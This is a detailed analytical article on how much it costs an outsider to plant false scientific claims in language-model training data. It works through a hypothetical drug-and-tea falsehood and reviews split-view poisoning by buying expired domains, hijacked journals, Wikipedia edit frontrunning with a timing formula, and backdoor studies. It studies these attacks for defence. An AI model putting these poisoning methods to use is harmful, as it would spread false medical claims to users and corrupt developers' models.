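# How cheaply an adversary can plant false scientific claims in AI training data

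## How training data is gathered and where false text can enter

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, mostly on text copied from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means adding material to that text to change what the trained model does. Much of the research on it concerns attackers who want a model to malfunction or ignore its safety rules, but an attacker could also want the model to present a falsehood as established fact.

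Suppose someone posts an article falsely claiming that a common blood-pressure tablet damages the liver when patients take it with a certain herbal tea. Before a future chatbot can repeat this to a patient who asks about the tea, a program that collects web pages has to copy the article. The developer's software then has to extract the text and keep it through several rounds of filtering. The claim has to appear often enough in training for the model to learn it, and the later training that turns the raw model into an assistant has to leave it in place. The attack can fail at any of these steps, and the attacker controls few of them.

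### From web page to corpus

A model acquires its factual knowledge mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection called the corpus. A current corpus contains trillions of tokens, the units in which a model processes text, each about three quarters of an English word. No one reads a corpus of that size, so software does almost all the checking that might keep a false page out.

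Most openly documented corpora start from Common Crawl, a foundation that runs a crawler (a program that moves from page to page, copying as it goes) and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl roughly every month, and the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that between 8 and 21 May the crawler copied 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts, including 668 million from addresses it had never visited before. New pages therefore get in in large numbers, but an obscure one is not guaranteed to be among them.

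The content a developer receives depends on how the dataset was released. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms of release. Some makers publish only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because storing the content would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Everyone who uses the list later has to download the content again, and gets whatever each address serves that day. Other makers, including Common Crawl and Wikipedia, publish a snapshot, a dated copy of the content itself, which is the same for every user.

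When a dataset is distributed as a list of links, an attacker can change the linked content for as long as people keep downloading it. A snapshot preserves each page as it was when copied, including any vandalism, even if the page is corrected the next day. Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning is practical for both kinds of dataset, though the link lists they examined point to images, while text corpora rely mostly on snapshots.

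Commercial developers seldom disclose how they turn a snapshot into a finished corpus. The Allen Institute for AI discloses this for its open model family, Olmo. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many web documents remained after each step.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
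| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Software first extracts the text from each page and discards the code. Filters then discard pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols, internal repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages that are not in English. Developers then remove duplicates. When several pages are nearly identical, the Olmo developers keep the most recently crawled one.

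A classifier, a small program trained to sort documents, then assigns each remaining document to one of 24 topics, and another gives it a quality score. The developers trained the quality classifier using chat conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, and general web pages as examples of bad text. Finally, they mix the sources. They trained many small models on different blends to find proportions that work well, and the results led them to raise the share of science and technology pages considerably. Within each topic, they drop the lowest-scoring pages and repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

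Pipelines differ in the order of these steps. The pipeline for *CuraWeb*, a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, removes exact copies before it applies its blocklist. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that the number of documents had fallen from 184.9 billion to 39.1 billion by that point. The order makes little difference to a planted page, which has to pass every step.

Barely 1% of the raw documents in the Olmo figures reach the final mix, but most of the loss after the first filters comes from removing duplicates, which doesn't affect a page that exists only once. As a crude estimate, such a page has around a 5% chance of entering the mix once the crawler has copied it, since 15% of documents pass the filters and about a third of the remaining pool enters the mix. A clearly written article on a respectable-looking site should do better, because that average includes a great deal of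 junk.

Removing duplicates hinders an attacker who relies on bulk, because a thousand identical copies of the tea article are reduced to one. But if that copy gets a high quality score, the developer's software may repeat it several times. No step checks statements against the facts. The filters select text by its form, so a well-written false statement can pass them.

Web pages supply about 76% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Another 14% comes from academic PDFs, which the institute gathered with its own crawler, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04%. The invented interaction could therefore enter the data through a page the attacker owns, a comment under someone else's article, an encyclopedia edit or a fabricated paper, and the odds of success differ for each.

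False text must also be online before the training data is collected. The report on Olmo 3 appeared in December 2025, but the model's Common Crawl data stops at the end of December 2024 and its Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023. An article posted in January 2025 would have been too late to enter the model's training data.

After the main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues continued with a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens. More than a fifth of these came from high-scoring Common Crawl pages, so the model trained on some web text a second time. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers (instruction tuning), train it to favour better responses over worse ones (preference training), and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct or useful output. These methods are meant to shape how the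 model responds, and any effect on a particular false belief about tea is incidental.

A developer who discovers the falsehood after training will be reluctant to start again. Olmo 3, a small model by commercial standards, has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its pretraining stages took about 47 of the 56 days of work, and renting the cluster for all 56 days would cost $2.75 million.

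### Backdoors, planted claims and retrieval

News about "poisoned" chatbots mixes up three things that work differently and cost different amounts.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. The best-known recent result in the field is a backdoor attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed only 250 documents to make models of several sizes produce gibberish after a trigger. A planted claim, such as the one in the tea article, has no trigger and is meant to change the answer that everyone gets to an ordinary question. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) point out in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that most poisoning studies use triggers, so there is less research on planting false scientific claims.

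There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 250 to planted claims. A trigger is typically a string that hardly ever occurs in honest text, so the model learns what should follow it almost entirely from the poisoned documents. When a false article is about a common blood-pressure drug, the model also learns from a great many honest documents that name the drug.

Even among backdoors, results vary with the attacker's goal. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested four aims separately, using poisoned text that made up 0.1% of the training corpus. A trigger for gibberish still worked after post-training, even when the share was cut to 0.001%. A trigger meant to unlock harmful answers did not survive post-training at 0.1%. Another aim, which the paper calls belief manipulation, used no trigger and is the closest of the four to planting a claim.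 Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, says that study tested simple backdoors with low-stakes effects and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour.

A planted claim is also easier to find than a backdoor, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. Routine testing does not reveal a backdoor because the testers do not know the phrase that triggers it, but someone who asks the right question and knows the true answer can spot a planted claim.

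Many chatbots also search the web while composing a reply, a process called retrieval, so a false page can introduce errors into their answers without entering their training data. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, tested this by publishing a made-up article on a personal website about technology journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, with results from a contest in South Dakota. He described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews quickly cited the made-up article's claims as fact, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

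No developer gathers data, filters it and pretrains a model that quickly, so the page must have reached the answers through search. The trick cost almost nothing, but it should stop working when the page disappears or the search engine ranks it lower. A claim learned in pretraining takes far longer to plant and stays in the model after its source is gone. Germain's success is therefore poor evidence of how expensive or difficult it is to plant a claim in pretraining data.

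The opposite confusion occurs when people see a chatbot cite a propaganda site and conclude that someone has tampered with its training. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a small peer-reviewed analysis of chatbots that refer to Kremlin-linked disinformation, found little evidence of such "grooming". It attributes the references to data voids, subjects on which there is little credible information to compete with an unreliable page.

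### Contested and uncontested claims

Such gaps also matter for training. A claim is contested if it contradicts true text already in the corpus, and uncontested if the corpus contains nothing about its subject.

The distinction follows one that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) drew in *Believe It or Not*, where they deliberately taught false facts to a finished model. Some of the falsehoods concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others contradicted reported events, technical knowledge or, in the most extreme cases, elementary science (for instance, that gravity follows an inverse cube law). The model adopted most of the falsehoods and maintained them when challenged, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle. Slocum and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, with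 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact and an equal number of ordinary web pages. An outsider's handful of articles in a corpus of billions would give a model much less exposure to a false claim. More plausible falsehoods are probably also easier to plant during pretraining, but the success rates may well differ.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, but its experiments suggest that this protection has limits. When the false answers in its main training sets followed a coherent rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. Models did prefer the truth over a false rule that was constructed differently, and the reason is still unknown. Models may therefore resist one consistent, repeated false story less than they resist the web's ordinary, scattered mistakes,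 although this may not apply to a single invented fact, which is not a rule.

The tea article shows that contested and uncontested claims can be hard to tell apart. Its claim is contested if pharmacology sites explicitly list the tablet and the tea as safe together, and uncontested if the tablet is new and nobody has written about the tea. The common case is in between, where many pages list the tablet's known interactions but don't mention the tea. A careful reader would treat that omission as evidence against the claim, but a model trained to predict text may not.

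### The attacker and the four questions

From here on, the attacker is an outsider with little money, no access to the developer's systems or staff, and no certainty about which pages anyone will collect. Carlini and colleagues also assume a relatively unskilled attacker with few resources, but theirs can read the published list of addresses and so knows which pages to target. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lacks this knowledge, so their influence on the corpus is indirect and probabilistic. They can, however, run publicly released filtering tools on a draft before posting it. This is realistic for open models such as Olmo, but it is unclear how much it helps against companies that keep their filters secret.

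Studies that measure how poisoned documents affect a model usually assume the attacker can already get them into the training data. Zhang's and Souly's teams, for example, added their documents directly. This is the right design for studying effects, but it doesn't show how an attacker would get the documents there, which Anthropic regards as the attacker's main constraint.

Four questions decide what the whole attempt costs:

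1. Can the attacker place the text where a dataset will collect it?
2. Does the text survive extraction, filtering and the removal of duplicates?
3. How many copies must the model see before it repeats the claim?
4. Does the effect last through post-training?

The answers to the first two questions together give the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on the web ends up in the final corpus. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who needs n planted documents in the corpus, each with inclusion probability p, must place about n/p of them. The total cost is that number times the cost of placing one. If n is 100, the attacker must place 2,000 documents at an inclusion probability of 5% and 100,000 at 0.1%. The answer to the fourth question can raise n, if planting more documents helps the claim last. It can also make the calculation irrelevant, because a claim that post-training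 removes is worth nothing to the attacker.

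## Buying expired domains that a dataset still points to

A dataset published as a list of links lets an attacker see which addresses to target. In a paper released in 2023 and published at a security conference in 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can take over some of those addresses by buying their expired domains. They call the method split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who later download from it see different content at the same address.

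The attack has four steps:

1. The dataset's maker visits an address, records it with a caption or label, and publishes the list without the content.
2. The site's owner stops paying for the domain name, the part of the address (such as example.org) that owners lease for a fixed period and have to renew.
3. The attacker registers the lapsed name and sets up a server that returns new content at the old address.
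4. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that receives the attacker's content, still paired with the original caption.

According to Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) in *Echoes of the Past*, a lapsed name with a generic ending such as .com typically passes through a grace period of 30 to 45 days, a 30-day redemption period and five days of pending deletion before it goes back on sale. Timing hardly matters after the attacker buys the name, because they hold the address for as long as they pay for it and every download in that time collects the new content.

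People are safe if they downloaded the dataset before an attacker bought the domains, or if they check each file against a cryptographic fingerprint of the original. But only two of the datasets in the study, both old collections of faces, came with suitable fingerprints, and most of the software for downloading those two didn't check them.

### How much of a dataset is for sale

Carlini's team began with ten datasets: three collections of faces, mostly of celebrities, and seven lists that pair images with captions taken from web pages. They looked up every domain in these datasets from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if the domain name system had no record of it all four times.

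The team counted a domain as buyable if it had expired and at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it for sale in August 2022. They excluded domains held by squatters, who register names to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

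| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
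| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |

The last three datasets appeared after the first version of the paper and still had no fingerprints. This matters because the conference's reviewers had objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked that protection.

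Older datasets generally have more expired domains, though COYO-700M has a larger share than LAION-400M, which came out a year earlier. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when the team checked it on 30 August 2022, the day of its release. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of its images, or about 750,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, so some of the first domains had time to expire before it was released.

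The paper's best-known figure is that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year or less. Earlier attacks on image models had succeeded with about that share of the data. It amounts to about 40,000 images in LAION-400M but only six in PubFig. Images in LAION-400M could be bought for a fraction of a cent each only because some lapsed domains hosted a great many of them. An attacker interested in one subject, such as a particular drug, would have to buy whichever lapsed domains covered it and would probably pay more per item.

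### Downloads, and a search for real attacks

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, the team bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests that arrived. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned no data.

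About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from sources unrelated to the datasets. The team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses that they controlled, including at least one on each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For CC-3M, these two rules reduced the monthly count from 2,401 visiting machines to 64.

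On this strict count, the team could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The paper gives the monitoring period as twelve months in one passage and six in another, so the rate is uncertain by a factor of two. Either way, people were still downloading these lists years after their release. Nobody knows how many of these downloads led to a trained model that anyone used.

The method had been available for years, so the team also looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original files, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. It belonged to a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison found two more candidates, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the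 registration lapse and re-encoded the images.

LAION-400M was harder to search because so many of its images had changed for innocent reasons. By August 2022, 183 million images differed from the originals, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence against a large attack on either dataset, but the sample could have missed a small one, and the search can't rule out attempts made after the paper publicised the method.

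### The test on an image model

The team then tested whether changing images alone would affect a model, using a copy of LAION-400M on their own machines. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. An attacker who buys a domain can replace the image but can't change the caption, which is stored in the published list, so the team used existing captions. For example, to make the model match an unrelated picture with the word "apple", they found 1,000 entries on buyable domains whose captions mentioned apples and replaced each image with that picture.

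They tried this with ten pictures, each paired with a different wrong label. The 1,000 altered images for each picture made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten would have cost no more than $1,000. The attack changed the classification of six of the ten pictures. With another ten pictures, they tried to make a safety filter flag harmless images as unsafe, and about 90% of those attempts succeeded.

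Ten targets are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and all twenty shared a single training run, so the model saw about 20,000 altered images in total. The experiment shows that an attacker can do damage without controlling the captions. But it taught the model to mislabel one exact picture, which the model saw a thousand times. A planted claim about a tablet and a herbal tea has to appear in answers to questions that people phrase in many different ways, and the image result doesn't show how many articles that would take.

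### Why the attack rarely works on text

A list of text pages would suit an attacker better than a list of images in one respect. A caption limits what a model can learn from a replaced image, but whoever controlled a text page's address would write all the training text collected from it.

But most language corpora come from snapshots, and someone who buys a domain later can't change the stored copy. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used open corpora. The attack therefore fails at its fourth step for most text, and the $60 figure is not the price of planting a claim in a language model.

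PDFs are a partial exception, and they matter for science because so many papers are in that format. Common Crawl cuts off files above a size limit, so a developer who wants the complete document has to download it from the original site, which may have a new owner. *CCpdf* (2023), which built a collection of PDFs found through Common Crawl, downloaded the files from their original addresses for this reason. It also took at most one English file from each domain to keep any single site from dominating, so an attacker would have needed a separate domain for every English document.

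This opening has since narrowed. Common Crawl raised its file-size limit from one megabyte to five with the crawl it released in March 2025, and according to *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026), the proportion of PDFs cut short fell from 25.7% to 6.8%. For web pages it fell from 2.2% to 0.04%, so developers have almost no reason to fetch a page again.

Nobody appears to have published a count of expired domains in a text corpus, even in 2025 or 2026. The table above includes Falcon RefinedWeb, which is a text corpus, but the paper doesn't specify which of its contents that row counts. The closest substitute is Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), which tested 999,989 addresses taken from Common Crawl. In October 2023, 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023 were no longer accessible. Many of these pages will have vanished from sites that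 still exist, so an attacker couldn't acquire them by buying an expired domain. The share an attacker could buy is therefore likely far smaller than Pew's figures, as it was for images.

### When a new crawl returns

An expired domain can still help an attacker plant text, because crawlers revisit sites. If the attacker owns the domain when Common Crawl next visits, the new snapshot records the attacker's page. This is ordinary publishing on a previously used domain rather than split-view poisoning, because everyone who uses that snapshot gets the same content.

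An expired domain's history may help an adversary get its pages crawled. In a mailing-list reply to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl wrote that the number of pages the crawler samples from a domain depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when fewer links separate the domain from the rest of the web. Links from other sites remain when a domain changes hands, so a medical society's former domain could start with a higher score than one registered last week, at least until those sites clean up their links. Nagel added that the crawler's database includes addresses whose domain name it had failed to find, so it may still list a lapsed site's old pages. He didn't say how often the crawler retries them.

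It is unknown how much an old domain improves the odds that Common Crawl copies a page. The gain may be small, since Common Crawl also copies a great many pages from new addresses. A respected name also wouldn't help much with filters like Olmo's, which judge the text and not the site's former owner, so the article about the tea would need to be just as well written on a medical society's old domain as on a new one.

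A malicious buyer would not stand out among the many people who re-register lapsed domains. The network security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 such re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, roughly a fifth of all new registrations. Most may well be harmless, since investors and security researchers also buy old names. Muzammil and colleagues, some of whom work at Infoblox, identified 1.5 million re-registrations in 32 days of 2025. About 66,000 of these domains received traffic from Infoblox's customers, and the team classed more than 9,000 as malicious, most often because they hosted gambling sites. The team's classifier would probably not have flagged a site that contained only false scientific articles, which the team was not looking for.

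Prices vary too much for $60 to be a guide here either. Infoblox once let one of its own domains lapse by mistake, and the new owner wanted $40,000 to give it back. But *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that some domains that people and programs still trust have little value to resellers, so an attacker can register them without entering an auction. The domain of a small, defunct patients' charity might be one of these.

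### Hijacked journals

Fraudsters already do something similar in scientific publishing. A hijacked journal is a website that uses a real journal's title and registration number without permission, usually to collect publication fees from authors. Some hijackers register the journal's own domain after it lapses. In 2015 the journalist John Bohannon checked some 12,000 indexed journals for *Science* and found 24 whose domains other people had recently registered. Two of these domains led to operating imitation journals, according to Plagiarism Today's *How to Steal an Entire Academic Journal*. Bohannon then bought one journal's lapsed domain to show how easy it was.

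More often, hijackers put a convincing copy of a journal's site at a similar address, according to *Hijacking a journal* (2015), a summary of Bohannon's article by the science editors' association EASE. Counts of hijacked journals therefore include many cases in which no one bought an expired domain. The main list had 380 journals on 12 October 2025, according to *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (2025). It has since passed 400, and Anna Abalkina, who maintains it, told Retraction Watch, a news site about research errors and fraud, that hijackers add 70 to 80 journals a year.

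Databases that scientists rely on have treated some of these sites as genuine. *Three journals' web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* (Abalkina, 2023) describes cases that began with a lapsed domain. Abalkina later catalogued 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus, a large commercial index of research. Seadle's *Hijackers target Scopus* reports that the index linked to the fake site in 23 cases, listed the fake site's papers under the real journal's name in 33, and did both in the other 11. Scopus eventually deleted all its links to journal homepages. Papers from hijacked journals have also appeared in Google Scholar and in the World Health Organization's database of COVID-19 research, and other researchers cite them.

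A journal site under false ownership can therefore get into an index that is supposed to vet its sources, and a general web crawler does no vetting. Nobody seems to have checked whether the papers have reached language models. Starting to check would be fairly easy, because Common Crawl has a public search tool that lists the pages it has captured from any address, and Abalkina's list supplies the addresses.

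The hijackers' motive is money. Abalkina estimates that some hijacked journals could earn more than $1 million within several months, partly through deals with paper mills, which sell ready-made manuscripts. The papers are often poor, and one study found plagiarism in 66% of its sample. There is no sign that anyone has used a hijacked journal to influence a model. The sites tend to be short-lived. When someone exposes the fraud, the operators often let the address expire in turn, but any snapshot made while the site was online keeps its papers.

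## Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, an attacker who edits Wikipedia pays nothing, but usually loses control of the page quickly because other editors look for vandalism and revert it by restoring an earlier version. If the attacker added a false sentence about the tea and the blood-pressure tablet at a random moment, editors would probably remove it before anyone collected the article for training.

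Developers who want Wikipedia's text mostly download a snapshot from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the encyclopedia. Later corrections don't reach that copy. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could estimate when the software that creates the snapshot would reach a given article and make an edit shortly before, which they call frontrunning. The false sentence has to last only until the software copies the article, possibly less than an hour later.

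### Predicting the moment of copying

In 2022, Wikimedia started a new snapshot of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software sorted all articles by ID number, split the list into blocks and copied several blocks in parallel, going through each in order. The whole process took nearly a day. An attacker therefore needed to know more than the date to time an edit, because the software might copy an article near the start of a block many hours before one near the end.

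However, Wikimedia published the start time of each snapshot, and the jobs moved through their blocks at nearly the same pace every time. If the software reached an article ten hours into one snapshot, it would reach the same article about ten hours into the next:

predicted copy time = new start + (previous copy time − previous start)

In an invented example, one snapshot started at 02:00 and the software copied the article about the tablet at 13:30, eleven and a half hours later. If the next snapshot starts at 03:15, the formula predicts that the software will copy the article at 14:45.

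Snapshots don't list when the software copied each article, so the team worked it out from Wikipedia's public record of edits. If a snapshot contains an edit from Monday but lacks one from Thursday, the software must have copied the article between the two. That range is too wide to be useful, but edits to other articles narrow it. Each job copies its articles in order, so it reached a given article after every edit that it captured in earlier articles and before every edit that it missed in later ones. The team then fitted a straight line through the narrowed ranges for each job.

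The fitted times were off by no more than 27 minutes on average. Using them to predict the next snapshot added up to about 30 minutes of error in most cases. The team therefore conservatively estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the actual copy time, on average.

### The odds of a successful edit

An edit fails if the attacker makes it after the software has copied the article, or so early that someone reverts it first. To find out how long false text lasts, the team examined edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by the wording of the editors' comments. About half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, but about 32% took more than an hour.

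The team combined the timing errors with these reversion times:

A(a) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − R(i, a)] × [1 − L(i, a)]

A is the average chance of success over all N articles, where an edit succeeds if it is made in time and is still there when the software copies the article. a is the time between the edit and the predicted copy. R(i, a) is the chance that someone reverts the edit to article i before the software copies it, and L(i, a) is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 if it comes in time.

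The team knew only a range of times when each article could have been copied, so in both parts of the formula they used the end of the range less favorable to the attacker. Suppose the range for the tablet's article is 14:15 to 14:45. An edit at 14:05 is in time, but it has to survive until 14:45. About a third of reverted edits last that long, so this article adds about 0.33 to the sum. An edit at 14:20 adds nothing, although it might have been included in the snapshot.

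The team tried many values of a, and with the best one, an attacker could have got false text into an estimated 6.5% of the articles they edited. This is far below 32%, probably because the attacker has to use the same gap for every article. A gap wide enough for articles with uncertain copy times gives editors more time to revert the false text in all the others.

The team calculated the 6.5% without editing Wikipedia, because they considered vandalising it unethical. They left out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on offenders' internet addresses, which would hinder anyone trying to change thousands of articles in a day. They also chose the best value of a with hindsight, though they think an attacker could estimate it well from older snapshots. On the other hand, the figure could be too low because they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could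 put the sentence back each time someone removed it.

A larger uncertainty for planted claims is that the study's reversion times cover only edits that someone reverted, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. They therefore don't show how long a plausible false claim would last. Editors can quickly recognise crude vandalism, but a plausible sentence about a drug interaction might stay for months, or an attentive editor might remove it at once because it lacks a good source.

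A more recent count also suggests that some corrections come very late. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) analysed about 467 million reverted edits across all of Wikimedia's sites. Editors had undone 55% of them within 48 hours, but 13% had stood for more than a year. The count includes every return to an exact earlier version, for any reason, so it is not a measure of vandalism. Some of the slowest reversions were on small dictionary sites, where more than 99% of reversions came in a later month than the original edit.

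A frontrun edit also has to be in the snapshot that a developer uses, because the next snapshot will contain the corrected article. If a developer is equally likely to pick any of twelve monthly snapshots, a single edit with a 6.5% chance of getting into one month's snapshot has only about a 0.5% chance of reaching that developer's corpus. The attacker can restore the odds to 6.5% by trying every month, though the risk of a ban grows with each attempt. But a false sentence that gets into a snapshot can stay in use for a long time. The Wikipedia copy used for Olmo 3 was 33 months old when the report on the model appeared.

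### Other languages

The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The estimated success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the copy times more predictable. Some of the low figures may be misleading, because Slovak and Slovenian Wikipedia have so few edits that the team could establish only wide ranges for their copy times. In such cases, the formula's cautious assumptions give a low result whatever the real risk.

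Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do. The developers of multilingual BERT, an early language model, trained it entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. A false medical claim in a small language could therefore make up a larger share of a model's training data on the subject, and fewer editors might be available to remove it.

### How Wikimedia releases its text in 2026

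Carlini's team told Wikimedia researchers about the weakness before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. The team suggested copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until editors had reviewed it. Wikimedia has since changed its process, but apparently for other reasons.

*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, records a decision of 12 January 2026 to release snapshots only once a month and to publish a new type of export alongside the old one. The run due on 20 January never started. The entry recommends the new files because they are more stable, and the discussion doesn't mention poisoning. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer chances but don't make the remaining copy times any harder to predict.

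The new exports could matter more, because the timing formula may not apply to them. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, Wikimedia now keeps a table with the current version of every page, updates it daily and uses it to produce the exports. The version of an article in an export may therefore depend on when the table last took in a change to that article, and no longer on the article's place in a queue. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how well an outsider could predict that time.

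The 2022 analysis may still apply to the older system's file of current articles, if that system still copies articles in order of ID. In the same discussion of the January decision, a Wikimedia engineer explained that the foundation has no plan to stop the older system from producing this file. The file is a natural choice for someone assembling a training corpus, who has little use for the full history of every page.

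Most people who build training corpora download such a file and strip out the formatting with their own software, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers several alternatives:

- a free dataset of 7.6 million English and 2.87 million French articles, last updated in May 2026
- bulk snapshots in more languages, which holders of a free account can request once a month
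- single articles on request, in their latest version
- a live stream of every change

Most major AI developers have signed up for the commercial service, according to a January 2026 Ars Technica report quoted in an online discussion that included aramis87. It is unclear how many use it for pretraining rather than retrieval. An edit made just before Wikipedia is copied would help an attacker little with retrieval, which can use the latest version of an article.

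The free dataset also gives each article two scores, one estimating the risk that its latest edit will be reverted and one rating the reliability of its references. Developers lose this sort of information when they flatten ordinary text dumps. A developer could use the scores to drop suspicious articles, but the software might not flag a false sentence about a tea if it is calmly worded and well formatted.

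### What one article is worth

Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train the original BERT, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection for language models, and 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the much larger corpus behind Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues cite the Dolma 3 figure in arguing that research on poisoning has concentrated too much on sources like Wikipedia.

Frontrunning would be impractical for an attacker who needs many documents. Getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot at a 6.5% success rate would take about 3,850 edits, all within the day or so that the copying lasts. This estimate ignores bans, and Wikipedia's editors would ban the attacker. The false interaction would also fit in few articles, perhaps only those on the tablet, the tea and a few related drugs.

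Those documents may have a disproportionate effect because some developers trust Wikipedia enough to repeat its text during training, and because other datasets draw on the same snapshots. For example, Carlini and colleagues note that some question-answering datasets depend on DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. An error in one snapshot can therefore spread to several resources and may remain there for months because they update infrequently. It is unknown how much this adds to a model's exposure to one false sentence.

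### Hoaxes that nobody removes

An attacker doesn't need to predict when a snapshot will be taken if nobody notices the edit. In February 2012, British students changed Wikipedia's article on the toaster to credit its invention to Alan MacMasters, who was one of them. A year later, one of the students created a biography of the fictitious inventor and kept embellishing it. Several newspapers and organisations repeated the story before someone exposed it in July 2022. The biography lasted long enough to appear in more than 110 monthly snapshots.

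An article about Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Australian Aboriginal god, lasted almost as long. An unregistered user created it in May 2005, during eleven minutes of activity on the site. It had two sentences and no sources, and Wikipedia did not delete it until March 2015.

Neither hoax is a scientific finding, but they suggest what kind of false claim can last. Nothing contradicted the article on the invented god, because nobody else had written about that god. Other people repeated the toaster story on their own sites, which cannot happen within the hour that a frontrun edit lasts. Each of those pages could also enter a web corpus, and deleting the Wikipedia article didn't correct them.

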